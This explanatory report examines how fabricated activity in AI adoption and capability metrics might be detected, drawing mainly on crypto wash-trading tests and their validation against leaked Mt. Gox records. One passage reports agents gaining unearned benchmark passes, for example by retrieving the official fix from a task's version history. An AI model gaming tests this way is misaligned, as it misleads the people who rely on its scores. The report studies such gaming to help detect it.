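# Detecting Fabricated Activity in the Metrics of AI Adoption and Capability

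## What counts as fabricated activity in AI metrics?

Investors, customers and governments judge artificial intelligence by a handful of published numbers: users, text processed, revenue and test scores. Many of these come from companies that benefit when the numbers are high, and outsiders can check few of them. Detecting fabricated activity means checking whether the records behind a number show the patterns that genuine activity would produce. Researchers did this with cryptocurrency exchanges and exposed a great deal of wash trading (trading with oneself, or with a partner by arrangement, to inflate volume). It is less clear whether the approach works for AI, partly because who keeps the records varies so much from one metric to another.

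Most of the products discussed here run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This training enables it to answer questions or write code. It reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word, and providers count and bill usage by the token. An agent is a language model that acts on its own over many steps, such as running commands or buying data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public ranking, usually of models by benchmark score or votes, though some employers have ranked their staff by how much AI they use.

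### The numbers and who keeps them

| Metric | Who records it | Who gains from a high figure | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The company that runs the product | The company and its investors | A total, when the company announces one |
| Tokens | The model provider; customers log their own share | The provider; staff whose employer ranks them by use | Announced totals and a few opt-in rankings |
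| Downloads | The site that hosts the software or model | Its developer | A running count, seldom who downloaded |
| Stars | GitHub, the main site for sharing code | The project's owners, including startups raising money | Each star, with its account and time |
| Agent payments | A public blockchain | Sellers, and promoters of the payment system | Every transfer, but not who controls the wallets |
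| Revenue | The company | The company and its shareholders | A headline figure; audited accounts if it is publicly listed |
| Preference votes | The site that collects them | The developer of the winning model | The ranking, plus any vote data the site releases |
| Benchmark scores | Whoever runs the test, often the developer | The developer | The score, and sometimes the recorded attempts |

A user count measures how many people used a product in a week or a month, while a token count measures how much they, or their software, used it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that when the software engineer Steve Yegge called AI adoption at Google shallow, Google cited 40,000 weekly users of agents, and Yegge responded with a threshold of four million tokens a day. In the study's own data, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, so a product can have many users even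 if most of them use it little.

Tokens are also an unstable unit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that models that reason at length before answering can use orders of magnitude more tokens for marginal gains in performance. Google's totals include the AI it builds into every search query, while improvements in efficiency lower the count. Monthly user figures for ChatGPT and Gemini miss nearly all enterprise use. Any of these factors could suddenly change a metric's trend without any false records.

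Outsiders seldom have access to usage logs. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which aimed to compare how organisations use tokens, started with logs from two organisations and simulated a population from them. The team had no access to billing data for the AI products that companies offer to end users. They later found Tokscale, a public leaderboard for users of coding assistants. Accounts join it by choice, so it mostly reflects people who are happy to share their usage publicly.

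Downloads and stars measure attention to software, including models that developers release for anyone to run. One automated job that fetches a file a thousand times can raise its download count as much as a thousand people can. GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show appreciation. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that stars track downloads and actual installations rather poorly. Venture capitalists look at stars anyway, which gives startups a reason to buy them. Merchants usually sell them in batches of 50 or 100.

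The newest of these counts is the number of payments made by agents. Under x402, the most widely deployed system for them, an agent requests a paid resource, receives the price, and signs a transfer of a stablecoin (a digital coin pegged to the dollar). An intermediary called a facilitator then submits the transfer to a public blockchain and pays the network fee. Anyone can inspect every payment, whereas outsiders can see far less of the data behind counts of users or tokens. But the blockchain doesn't record who controls a wallet, and since the payer is not charged the fee, one operator can pay itself millions of times at almost no cost. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) conclude from this in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the raw count cannot measure adoption.

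AI companies usually quote revenue as an annualized figure, which takes the sales of a short period, typically a month, and multiplies them up to a year. Investors treat this figure for OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest signal of demand for AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. The two companies count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. In October 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by Anthropic's, as Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Both companies comply with US accounting rules. Chang (2026), in *AI startups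 face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth*, described a cruder problem that founders and investors have raised about startups, which is that some figures may not clearly separate active business from contracts that have yet to produce a sale.

Preference votes and benchmark scores measure quality rather than use. A website typically collects votes by showing each visitor two answers from unnamed models and asking which is better, then ranks the models using votes from many visitors. A benchmark score comes from a verifier, often a program that checks whether an answer is right or whether code passes its tests. For an agent, the trajectory is a fuller record than the score because it contains the sequence of actions and observations in one attempt, which shows how the agent reached its result.

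### Invented, padded, picked or mistaken

Fabricated activity is recorded use, approval or performance that did not happen as the record implies. Suppose a chatbot company announces that its weekly messages have risen from 10 million to 14 million, but the extra 4 million came from a script that its staff ran through 50,000 made-up accounts. Those messages exist, but no customers sent them. A bought GitHub star is also fabricated, even when a real person clicks the button, because a star stands for approval and the buyer paid for the click. He et al. take this view and count stars as fake if repository owners bought them, swapped them or rewarded them with gifts. Gifts are the hardest case to classify, since someone who stars a database to win a mug may also like the database.

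The extra messages might instead come from a real client whose managers rank employees by AI use, so employees now ask the chatbot to summarise reports that nobody will read. This is padded activity, which is real use done mainly to raise a count. A close counterpart is "tokenmaxxing", a 2026 corporate trend of running up token use. Meta held an internal competition that rewarded it, and the trend lifted revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that Amazon also had a usage leaderboard, which it had scrapped by June. Padding is difficult for any forensic test because every record accurately shows a request that a person made, a model answered and somebody paid for.

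Selective reporting means publishing only the best of several genuine results. A company might look at eight recent weeks, find seven of them flat, and announce only the eighth. Annualized revenue makes this easy because the company chooses which period to multiply. Huxiu's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reached its figure of over $800 million by multiplying a single August week by 52. That is about $67 million a month, compared with an average of $19 million a month in the first half of the year. Growth presumably explains part of the gap, but only later accounts can show how much. Its competitor Zhipu disclosed two figures together, about $1.6 billion from a month times 12 and over $2 billion from a week times 52, so readers could see how much the choice of period changed the result.

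An update to the chatbot could also have started logging a message twice whenever a connection dropped. This would be an honest error, but like the script, it would create records of use that never happened. OpenAI's $20 billion gap comes from two different definitions of a sale, not from a miscount.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can inflate benchmark scores. Suppose the imaginary company's next model gains ten points on a mathematics benchmark because the company trained it on web data that included a student forum where the answers had been posted. The score overstates the model's ability, although nobody intended to cheat. If an employee had added the answers on purpose, the score could be the same.

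Agents can also distort a score by getting full credit without really solving the task. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call this an unearned pass. The agent may have found the official fix in the task's version history, or a lax verifier may have accepted incomplete work. Luo and colleagues call it a violation only if the trajectory contains evidence that there was a concrete way around the test, that the agent knowingly took it, and that this affected the grade. If any of this evidence is missing, they still consider the pass unearned but do not call it cheating.

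### What a statistical test can establish

A statistical test measures how far records depart from an expected pattern. Establishing why they depart from it requires other evidence, such as a seller's invoice, an internal message or a trajectory.

A gambler who suspects that a coin favours heads tosses it 20 times and gets 16 heads. The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation under test, here that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, which for 16 or more heads is about 0.6%. It is not the probability that the coin is fair. If the coin came out of someone's pocket, it is still more likely to be fair than loaded, because loaded coins are so rare.

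To test many coins, the gambler needs a fixed rule, such as flagging any coin that lands heads 15 or more times in 20 tosses. This rule flags a fair coin about 2.1% of the time. That is its false-positive rate, the share of honest cases that a test flags. Power is the share of dishonest cases that it flags, which depends on how dishonest they are. The rule flags a coin that lands heads 70% of the time in only about 42% of trials, and a 60% coin in about 13%. More data increases power. With 100 tosses and a threshold of 61 heads, the false-positive rate is still just under 2%, but the power against the 70% coin rises to about 98%. Passing the test on a small sample is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

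For most AI metrics, no theory predicts honest activity the way symmetry predicts the behaviour of a fair coin. No theory fixes, for example, how many messages an honest user sends at four in the morning. Investigators therefore have to take the expected pattern from a reference class, meaning data they believe to be honest and can compare with the suspect data. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) explains that this can be the past behaviour of the same system or the behaviour of similar systems. Either can mislead if the honest data came from different conditions. If a gambler knows coins only from tossing them, and the suspect coin's owner spins it on a table, the spinning might account for the difference. Agent payments raise the same problem. Detectors for other markets treat machine-like timing and identical small amounts as signs of faking, but Ling and colleagues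 observe that an honest agent that pays a fixed tenth of a cent per request produces both.

Ground truth is independent knowledge of which records are fake. For coins it could come from a workshop that weights 50 of them, leaves 50 alone and keeps a list. Running the test on all 100 would then give estimates of its power and false-positive rate that do not rest on an assumed model. Real cases are rarely so tidy:

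- He and colleagues checked their detector of fake stars against a confirmed malware campaign, where it found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. This is an estimate of power for one kind of campaign. A false-positive rate would need accounts that are certainly honest.
- Luo and colleagues had two people label 39 agent attempts as legitimate, unearned or a violation. The two agreed on 31, and the automated judges matched them on all 31, but that comparison leaves out the very cases that people found hard.
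- For x402 payments, Ling and colleagues had no labels of genuineness at all.

A lack of ground truth also limits which methods can be used. Bolton and Hand distinguish between supervised and unsupervised methods. Supervised methods learn from labelled examples of fraudulent and honest behaviour, and can find only the types of fraud that have occurred before. Unsupervised methods look for the cases most unlike the norm. They need no labels, but they can also flag honest customers with odd habits.

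Even a very accurate test would not justify an accusation by itself. The gambler's coin may be lopsided because of a fault at the mint, and its owner may not know. Bolton and Hand argue that statistical analysis alone can seldom make anyone certain of a fraud, and that it should produce a suspicion score to help investigators decide where to look. How much weight such a score deserves depends on three questions: what honest data should look like, how anyone knows that (including whether the reference class resembles the data under suspicion), and how often someone has checked the test against cases where the answer was already clear.

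## How was fake trading volume in crypto detected, and were the tests right?

A cryptocurrency exchange matches buyers with sellers and charges a fee on each trade. Many customers find an exchange through a ranking website, and in 2019 the dominant site, CoinMarketCap, ranked exchanges almost purely by the trading volume they reported. Few governments policed those reports, so an exchange could climb the ranking by trading with itself. But exchanges also published the time, price and size of each trade, without the traders' names. Faking volume therefore meant producing millions of believable trades, which is harder than producing one believable total.

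Cong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, looked for fake trades in those records. Their data covered about 448 million trades in Bitcoin, Ethereum, Litecoin and Ripple on 29 exchanges between 9 July and 3 November 2019. Their reference class was Bitstamp, Coinbase and Gemini, whose New York licences required them to submit detailed transaction records to the state. They treated the other 26 exchanges as unregulated and divided them by web traffic into ten better-known "Tier 1" exchanges, including Binance, and sixteen obscure "Tier 2" ones.

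### Three tests of trade size

The first test uses Benford's law, under which leading digit d appears with frequency log10(1 + 1/d). The leading digit is the first nonzero digit, so it is 2 for a trade of 0.0274 bitcoin. Under the law, the leading digit is 1 in 30.1% of cases, 2 in 17.6%, and 3 in 12.5%, with the share falling steadily to 4.6% for 9.

Genuine trades should roughly follow this pattern because wealth grows and shrinks by percentages. Suppose a trader's usual order grows by 10% a month. It takes more than seven months to get from 1 bitcoin to 2, but about one month to get from 9 to 10, so the order spends far longer with a leading 1 than with a leading 9. Pooling orders from many traders of very different wealth produces the same pattern. A crude bot that picks sizes evenly between 0.1 and 1 bitcoin would produce each leading digit about 11% of the time.

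Cong and colleagues measured the misfit with the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Here Oᵢ is the observed frequency of leading digit i, Eᵢ is the frequency expected under Benford's law, and the sum runs over the nine digits. A value above about 15.5 fails at the 5% level. Coinbase's bitcoin trades scored 2.7, while those of Fcoin, a Tier 2 exchange, scored 114.8.

That 5% is not a false-positive rate in the ordinary sense, because the team ran the chi-squared test on the digits' relative frequencies instead of raw counts. With millions of trades, the standard test on raw counts rejects even trivial departures from Benford's law. On Coinbase, for example, 32.75% of bitcoin trades began with 1, compared with the expected 30.10%, and on raw counts this small surplus alone would have failed the exchange once it had about 7,000 trades. Using relative frequencies to test whether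 the departure is large is sensible, but the line between large and small is a convention.

The second test looks for clustering of trade sizes at round numbers. Someone who buys bitcoin by hand is more likely to order 0.02 than 0.0187, whereas a program that invents trades usually draws sizes at random. For each currency, the team defined a base unit worth roughly a dollar (0.0001 bitcoin at 2019 prices) and examined sizes that were multiples of 100 or 500 units. Around each round size they drew a window, then compared the share of trades at the round size with the share at the most popular unrounded size nearby. On Bitstamp, for instance, 16.42% of the trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin were for exactly 0.02, and the most popular unrounded size had only 2.54%. They then combined the windows in a t-statistic:

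t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average difference between the round and unrounded shares, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and n is the number of windows. Honest markets should give a large positive t. Bitstamp's was 14.5 for bitcoin at multiples of 100 units, and that of KuCoin, a Tier 1 exchange, was −2.7.

The null hypothesis is that trades do not cluster at round numbers, so an exchange passes only if the test rejects it. This reverses the usual burden of proof. An honest exchange could fail because it has too few trades to show a preference for round numbers, or because its customers mostly trade by algorithm.

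The third test concerns the largest trades. In many financial markets, the chance that a trade exceeds size x follows a power law:

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The tail exponent α says how quickly large trades become rare. If α is 1.5, doubling the size threshold leaves about 35% as many trades above it. One explanation is that the sizes of investment funds follow a similar pattern, and the largest funds trade as much as they can without moving the price against themselves. Earlier studies of stock markets had mostly found exponents between 1 and 2, so the team required the same of crypto. They took the largest 10% of trades and estimated α in two ways, by fitting a straight line to the data on logarithmic axes and by using the Hill estimator:

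α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

where x_min is the size at which the tail starts and n is the number of trades in it. Both estimates had to fall between 1 and 2. Coinbase's bitcoin trades gave 1.76 and 1.19. KuCoin's Ripple trades gave 5.98 and 5.58, which means that large trades were far too scarce. Of the three tests, this one has the least theory behind its pass mark, because the range comes from what other markets happened to show.

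The regulated exchanges passed every test in every currency. An earlier draft of *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) also gives the average failure rate for each tier. These averages appear below with the published results.

| | Regulated | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| Violate Benford's law in at least one currency | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| No clustering at multiples of 100 units in any currency | 0 | 3 | 8 |
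| Tail exponent outside the range in at least one currency | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Average share of tests failed | 0% | 20.6% | 61.8% |

The team ran twelve tests on most exchanges, three in each of four currencies, so a few failures could have come from chance. It therefore combined the three p-values for each currency on each exchange using Fisher's method, which computes −2 Σ ln pᵢ and rejects the null hypothesis when the total is too large. Three quarters of the Tier 2 exchanges still failed. Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent, but the three tests for each currency used the same trades.

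Failing a test also doesn't show who made the odd trades. Fcoin paid customers in its own tokens for trading, which gave them a reason to trade with themselves. It also gave them a reason to make real trades with strangers that they would otherwise have skipped, which would be padded activity. An exchange's own bot might produce much the same patterns.

### From failed tests to a percentage

Cong and colleagues also used round numbers to estimate how much volume was fake. They assumed that nearly all wash trades are unrounded, because bots make them. Honest trades can be unrounded too, so the researchers needed to know how much unrounded volume honest traders normally produce for a given amount of rounded volume.

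Suppose that honest markets have 2 units of unrounded volume for every rounded unit, and an exchange reports 100 rounded units and 900 unrounded ones. At the honest ratio, 100 rounded units would come with only 200 unrounded ones. The other 700 are the estimated fake volume, which is 70% of the exchange's total of 1,000.

The actual calculation replaced the fixed ratio with a regression on weekly data from the three regulated exchanges:

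ln(unrounded volume) = a + b × ln(rounded volume) + error

The team then used the fitted line to predict each unregulated exchange's legitimate unrounded volume and counted any unrounded volume above that as wash trading. By this method, 77.5% of all volume on the unregulated exchanges was fake. The unweighted average across exchanges was 70.9%, and the median was 79.1%. Tier 1 exchanges averaged 53.4% and Tier 2 exchanges 81.8%.

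The estimate depends heavily on the honest ratio. If the imaginary exchange above had unusually many algorithmic traders, and its honest ratio was 5 instead of 2, the estimate would fall from 70% to 40%. At a ratio of 9 it would be zero. Cong and colleagues argue that trading algorithms work in much the same way on every exchange. They also used each pair of regulated exchanges to predict the third, and on average this wrongly labelled less than 5% of the third's volume as fake. That result supports using the method on exchanges that resemble Coinbase, but it is weak evidence about honest trading on a young exchange with different customers.

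A second version of the regression took account of each exchange's age, rank and web traffic. The overall estimate fell only from 77.5% to 71.4%, but some individual estimates moved a great deal:

- Bittrex went from 51.7% to 18.9%.
- Bitfinex went from 1.9% to 31.3%.
- Digifinex went from 94.4% to 68.7%.

The published margins of error for these three exchanges are only a few percentage points because they account for random variation in the data but not for the choice of model. I trust the finding that fake volume was widespread much more than the figure for any one exchange.

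The tests and the estimates also disagree in some cases. Bitfinex failed Benford's law in two currencies, yet the main estimate put its wash trading at only 1.9%. Bgogo fitted the law almost perfectly, yet the main estimate put its wash trading at 99.99%. Such disagreements can occur because a bot can spread its trades over the leading digits in the right proportions and still never use a round number. An alternative estimate in the 2021 draft, based on Benford's law alone, found that only 16.3% of the volume on unregulated exchanges was fake. Cong and colleagues regard this as a lower bound because the method misses fake trades that raise all nine digits in proportion. Even so, the gap between 16% and 77% reflects the uncertainty better than the margins of error do.

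The estimates fit the exchanges' incentives. New exchanges have the most to gain from being noticed, and unregulated exchanges less than five years old had an average estimated fake volume of 81.3%, compared with 47.8% for older ones. But all three regulated exchanges were also at least five years old, so if young exchanges attract a different kind of honest trader, the method would produce a similar gap.

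Exchanges could improve their CoinMarketCap rank by faking volume. Rank and reported volume had a correlation of −0.995, where −1 would mean that more volume always brought a better (lower) rank number. The paper gives two figures for how far an exchange could rise if 70% of its volume was fake: 46 places in the introduction and "more than 25" in the results. The second seems more accurate, because under the fitted line, rank = 416.3 − 19.2 × ln(volume), removing 70% of an exchange's volume lowers its position by about 23 places.

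Earlier, in March 2019, the asset manager Bitwise presented evidence to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that 95% of trading volume was fake. Others later questioned that figure, as Aloosh and Li note in *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading* (2023). Bitwise had used software to read live trades off the exchanges' websites, and found that suspect exchanges had wider gaps between buying and selling prices, larger orders and strange patterns of volume over time. Exchanges denied the allegations. That July, Alameda Research, a trading firm affiliated with the exchange FTX, published a rebuttal with its own scoring system, which classed volume as 100%, 50% or 0% fake depending on how many checks it passed. Cong and colleagues criticise Bitwise for limited data and a lack of formal tests, and Alameda for imprecision. Other analysts compared volume with web traffic, a method that also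 drew objections. None of these groups, including Cong's, knew which trades were fake.

### Checking the tests against the Mt. Gox records

Aloosh and Li had some of that missing ground truth from Mt. Gox, the first major bitcoin exchange and for a time almost the only one. When it collapsed in February 2014, hackers leaked its internal records, which included account numbers for the buyer and seller in each trade. If the two numbers match, the account traded with itself.

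Aloosh and Li removed duplicate records and found 115,275 such self-trades between 26 June 2011 and 20 May 2013. These made up 2.1% of the 5,548,867 trades in that period and 1.4% of the bitcoin volume, though up to 60% of volume on some days. They involved 2,887 of the exchange's 98,391 active accounts, and all 2,887 also traded with others. The self-trades began just after the exchange reopened following a hack and stopped abruptly when US authorities seized $5 million from its American branch.

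Aloosh and Li then separated the self-trades from the other trades and ran the published tests on each group. A good test should flag the self-trades but not the others.

| Test | Self-trades | Other trades | Right way round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benford's law: χ², where a high value is suspicious | 69.7 | 7.9 | Yes |
| Clustering: size ranges with significant peaks at round numbers | 1 of 12 | 11 of 12 | Yes, after an adjustment |
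| Power law: two estimates of α, which should lie between 1 and 2 | 1.88 and 1.58 | 2.67 and 2.05 | No |
| Log-normal: distance of trade counts from the expected curve | 0.22 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Structural breaks: sudden shifts per month in log volume | 7.3 | 0 | Yes |

The last two tests come from Amiram, Lyandres and Rabetti's study of fake volume on crypto exchanges. One assumes that the logarithm of honest activity in ten-minute intervals follows a bell curve. The other, a structural break test, assumes that honest activity has few abrupt changes of level. Both gave the right answer, but the comparison was biased in their favor. There was only about one self-trade per ten-minute interval on average, and counts that small cannot follow a smooth curve, honest or not. A fairer comparison would have used a random sample of honest trades equal in number to the self-trades. The structural break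 test also worked only on logarithms, since the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant on the raw figures.

The clustering test failed at first because neither group's trades clustered under the 2019 definition of a round number. During the Mt. Gox period, bitcoin rose from about $1 to about $400, and trades ranged from a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin to more than 34,000 bitcoins, so no single unit could describe what people considered round. Aloosh and Li then sorted trades into size ranges and gave each its own unit, so that a round trade might be a multiple of 0.1 bitcoin in one range and of 10 in another. The test then separated the groups well, but Aloosh and Li already knew which trades were fake when they adjusted it. An investigator who didn't know could have concluded from the original test that the entire exchange was fake.

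The power-law test did worse, passing the self-trades and flagging the honest ones. One likely reason is that its accepted range came from stock markets and later bitcoin data, and nobody had shown that the range applied to bitcoin trading in 2011. The test also uses only the largest tenth of trades, while the median self-trade was just 0.01 bitcoin, compared with 0.62 for other trades. Cong and colleagues reply that the many small wash trades, or bitcoin's volatile price, may explain the result without discrediting the method.

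A difference in formulas may be a simpler explanation. Aloosh and Li print the Hill formula with an extra "1 +" in front of the expression given earlier, so it estimates the exponent of the density curve, which is one higher than α. If their results follow the printed formula, subtracting one gives 1.67 and 1.05 for the honest trades, which is inside the range, and 0.88 and 0.58 for the self-trades, which is outside it. The test would then have been right. Cong and colleagues print the same formula, but some of their reported values are below 1, which it can't produce, so they must have subtracted the one. Someone would need to rerun the Mt. Gox calculation to settle this, so the power-law test remains unproven for now.

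A more serious limitation is that Aloosh and Li tested self-trades and other trades separately, but an investigator sees them mixed together. Their appendix more realistically compares all trades on days with some self-trading to all trades on days with none. Benford's law flagged neither set, with a χ² of 8.5 for days with self-trading and 4.7 for days without. The clustering test made the days with self-trading look more genuine, finding significant peaks in 11 of 12 size ranges on those days and in only 5 of 12 on the others. The clean days probably had too few trades to show significant clustering, and the test treats its absence as a sign of fake trading. At Mt. Gox, where roughly one trade in fifty was a self-trade, an outsider could not have used these tests to identify which days to investigate.

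Shorter periods gave better results. Aloosh and Li divided the data into ten-minute windows and tried to predict which ones contained self-trades, using only public information. Their index relies on the fact that self-trades add to the number of trades and tend to be small. It compares each window with those from a full day ending an hour earlier, and counts how many of them had both fewer trades and a larger median trade size. A high count suggests that the window contains self-trades.

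They judged the index with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots power against the false-positive rate as the threshold for suspicion changes. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, and a better method produces a curve above it. The index stayed clearly above the diagonal, as did similar indices based on Benford's law, the share of unrounded trades, and distance from the log-normal curve. None of these three did clearly better than the simple count, and combining all four barely improved detection.

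Aloosh and Li describe this as out-of-sample predictive power, but every window came from Mt. Gox, and they chose the index's components after studying that exchange's self-trades. They also applied the index to nine other exchanges, where they had no ground truth to check it against. They didn't recommend a threshold, so the curves show that the methods help distinguish fake trading from honest trading, but not how many honest windows an investigator would wrongly flag. A version that used hourly totals instead of individual trades was much less accurate.

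The 2.1% is a lower bound on wash trading. Mt. Gox did not require customers to prove their identity, so one person could open several accounts and trade between them. Separate people could also arrange to trade back and forth. Aloosh and Li looked for groups of accounts whose trades cancelled out within a day, but found only 1,956 more trades. This kind of search works better on public blockchains. Adding trades among accounts they suspected belonged to exchange insiders raised the total to 2.8%. If they also counted every trade between two accounts that had each traded with themselves at some point, the total rose to 34.3%, but many of those trades were probably genuine. The wash trades they missed are still in the "honest" group, which probably makes the tests look slightly worse than they are.

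Even the self-trades may not all be deliberate. Aloosh and Li point out that a trading bot's buy and sell orders could match each other by mistake, which would inflate volume just as much as deliberate self-trading.

The leaked Mt. Gox records support the idea that trades with oneself have different leading digits and fewer round sizes than ordinary trades. But they can't be used to test the 77.5% estimate for 2019, when hundreds of exchanges were competing for rank and so had an incentive to fake trades that Mt. Gox hardly had. In a legal settlement in July 2020, the Canadian exchange Coinsquare admitted to about 840,000 wash trades worth some 590,000 bitcoins. This shows that fake trading existed in the later period, but not that the tests could detect it, because Coinsquare wasn't one of the 29 exchanges in the study.

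### The conditions that made the tests work

These methods need many individual records. A single total, such as 50 million, has only one leading digit, so there is no distribution to test. If an exchange had reported only its daily volume, Cong and colleagues would have had about 118 numbers per currency instead of millions. The weak results from hourly totals at Mt. Gox show how much aggregation limits these tests. Fake records must also make up a large share of the data, or be concentrated in periods that the investigator can isolate, because a small share spread through genuine records barely changes the overall pattern.

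The tests based on Benford's law and the power law also need sizes that span several orders of magnitude. Crypto trades range from a few cents to millions of dollars, which is wide enough for the leading digits to follow the expected pattern. Genuine data with a narrow range can fail the Benford test, as adult heights in centimetres would because nearly all of them begin with 1. If a platform fixes its prices or limits the size of a transaction, genuine records can fail both tests.

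Clustering instead requires that people choose the numbers. The roundness estimate treats unrounded volume as suspicious only because human traders tend to choose round sizes and bots usually don't. A lack of round numbers is very weak evidence of fabrication when software makes most of the genuine decisions, and fabricated activity may be rounder than genuine activity if software has round default settings. Even with human traders, the investigator has to know which numbers they treat as round, and at Mt. Gox those numbers changed with the price.

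The reference class is the hardest condition to meet. Cong and colleagues had three exchanges that were legally required to hand over their records and could lose their licences. Even so, one of them, Coinbase, was fined over wash trading from several years earlier, according to the 2021 draft. But the three traded the same currencies in the same months as the suspects, often with the same kinds of algorithm, so a large difference needed an explanation.

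It also helped that exchanges did not expect the tests. Cong and colleagues collected their data before anyone had widely applied Benford's law to crypto, and they suggest that some exchanges may since have started faking trades that follow it. A forger can easily draw trade sizes with the right leading digits, and rounding some of them is not much harder. Passing all three tests at once takes more care, but a forger who has read the paper knows which patterns to reproduce. Passing the tests was therefore stronger evidence of honesty in 2019 than it would be today.

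## Do tests of digits, sizes and timing work on AI usage data?

The tests in the previous section suited crypto trades because there were millions of trades, their sizes varied enormously, and people chose many of those sizes. AI usage records seldom have all three properties, and no published study appears to have validated Benford's law, a rounding test or a tail test on them. Researchers have applied Benford's law to other numbers in AI. *Benford's Law as a Distributional Prior for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) studies model weights, the values a model learns in training, and *Benford's Curse* (2025) studies the digits of numbers that models write.

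### Which records could support a test?

| Record | Leading digits | Round numbers | Size of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | Weak, because software fixes many sizes | No | No, because models limit how much text they accept |
| Downloads per model | Possible for a whole site, but not for one model | No | Possible for a whole site, if someone first measures honest tails |
| Session times | Weak, because of time-outs | No | No, for the same reason |
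| Published totals | No, because there are too few | No, because companies round them | No, because there are too few |

People don't choose how many tokens to send a chatbot the way they choose how much bitcoin to buy. The count depends on the text, and software supplies much of that. Suppose a coding assistant adds 12,000 tokens of standing instructions to every request, and users' questions add between 50 and 3,000 more. Every request then has between 12,050 and 15,000 tokens, so every leading digit is 1 and an honest company's data badly fails a test of Benford's law. Limits on reply length also create clusters. If the limit is 4,096 tokens, every reply that reaches it has a leading digit of 4. Agents also typically resend their growing history at each step, so one task produces a series of related sizes, which violates the chi-squared test's assumption that records are independent.

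Fake requests are also easier to disguise than fake trades. A wash-trading bot has to invent a size for each trade, but a script that runs fake chatbot accounts can send real prompts to the real model, which determines the length of each response. The forger has to pay for the computing but doesn't need to know statistics. If the script copies its prompts from actual customers, its token counts will look almost exactly like theirs.

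Download counts come closest to meeting the conditions, since across a large site they range from zero to many millions. But if a developer is accused of inflating one model's downloads, the suspicious total is a single number, which is too little data for a digit test. Daily counts help little because they usually cover a narrow range. If a model gets 8,000 to 12,000 downloads a day, its daily counts can start only with 8, 9 or 1.

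Session times range from seconds to hours, but many services end a session after a fixed idle period. With a 30-minute time-out, the software may log a session with only one question as lasting zero minutes or 30, depending on whether it counts the idle time.

Leading-digit tests don't work on published totals. A common rule of thumb for the chi-squared test is to expect at least five cases in each category, which for leading digit 9 requires about 109 numbers. A company that announced its user count every month would take about nine years to publish that many. Companies also often announce milestones such as 100 million or 500 million, so accurate figures can have too many leading 1s and 5s.

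### Benford's law on social networks and in elections

The most encouraging results on platform data come from social networks. *Benford's Law Applies To Online Social Networks* (Golbeck, 2015) examined counts of friends, followers and posts on five sites, and nearly all of them followed Benford's law. The exception was the number of accounts that each Pinterest user followed, where far more counts than expected began with 5. Pinterest made new users choose at least five interests to follow, and few later removed any. An investigator who didn't know about this rule could have suspected large-scale fraud among the 39.6 million users in the sample.

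Golbeck also scored 20,988 Twitter users who each followed at least 100 accounts. For each user, Golbeck counted how many accounts each of those followed accounts was itself following, then correlated the first digits of the counts with Benford's law. Almost all of the 170 users with a correlation below 0.5 looked suspicious, and only two seemed legitimate. Most of the 170 belonged to a network of Russian bots that followed one another and posted random snippets of literature. A very low score is therefore a good reason to inspect an account, but Golbeck didn't report a similar inspection of users with higher scores, so we don't know what share of fake accounts the test catches.

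Correlation can also fail to detect large numbers of bots. Suppose a population fits Benford's law perfectly, and bots join it whose leading digits are spread evenly from 1 to 9. Every digit's frequency moves the same fraction of the way towards one ninth, so the frequencies still lie on a straight line when plotted against Benford's. The correlation stays at exactly 1, even if 90% of the accounts are bots. Golbeck's site-wide correlations, all above 0.99, therefore can't rule out extensive fabrication.

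A later paper, *Benford's Law can detect malicious social bots*, reports that bought retweets and bought Facebook likes also violated the law, while legitimate users followed it. But departures can have other causes. *Connectivity in Social Networks* (2015) mentions both fake accounts and people who pad their friend lists to show off.

Benford's law has a much worse record on elections. *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook, 2011) tested it on simulated contests and on real elections that other investigations had found to be either fraudulent or probably clean. The law identified fraud about as well as a coin toss. This result counts for more than a good fit on unlabelled data because it could be checked against independent findings of fraud. Vote counts also resemble token counts in that administrators restrict their range by drawing the boundaries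 of polling districts, just as software restricts the size of requests.

### When a large sample makes everything look suspicious

A large AI provider could supply millions of records, but this brings back the problem that Cong and colleagues avoided by using relative frequencies. On raw counts, the chi-squared statistic grows with the number of records, N:

χ² = N × Σ (oᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ

where oᵢ and eᵢ are the observed and expected proportions of leading digit i. Suppose the data fit perfectly except that half a percentage point has moved from leading digit 2 to leading digit 1. Then

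χ² = N × 0.005² × (1/0.301 + 1/0.176) ≈ 0.000225 × N

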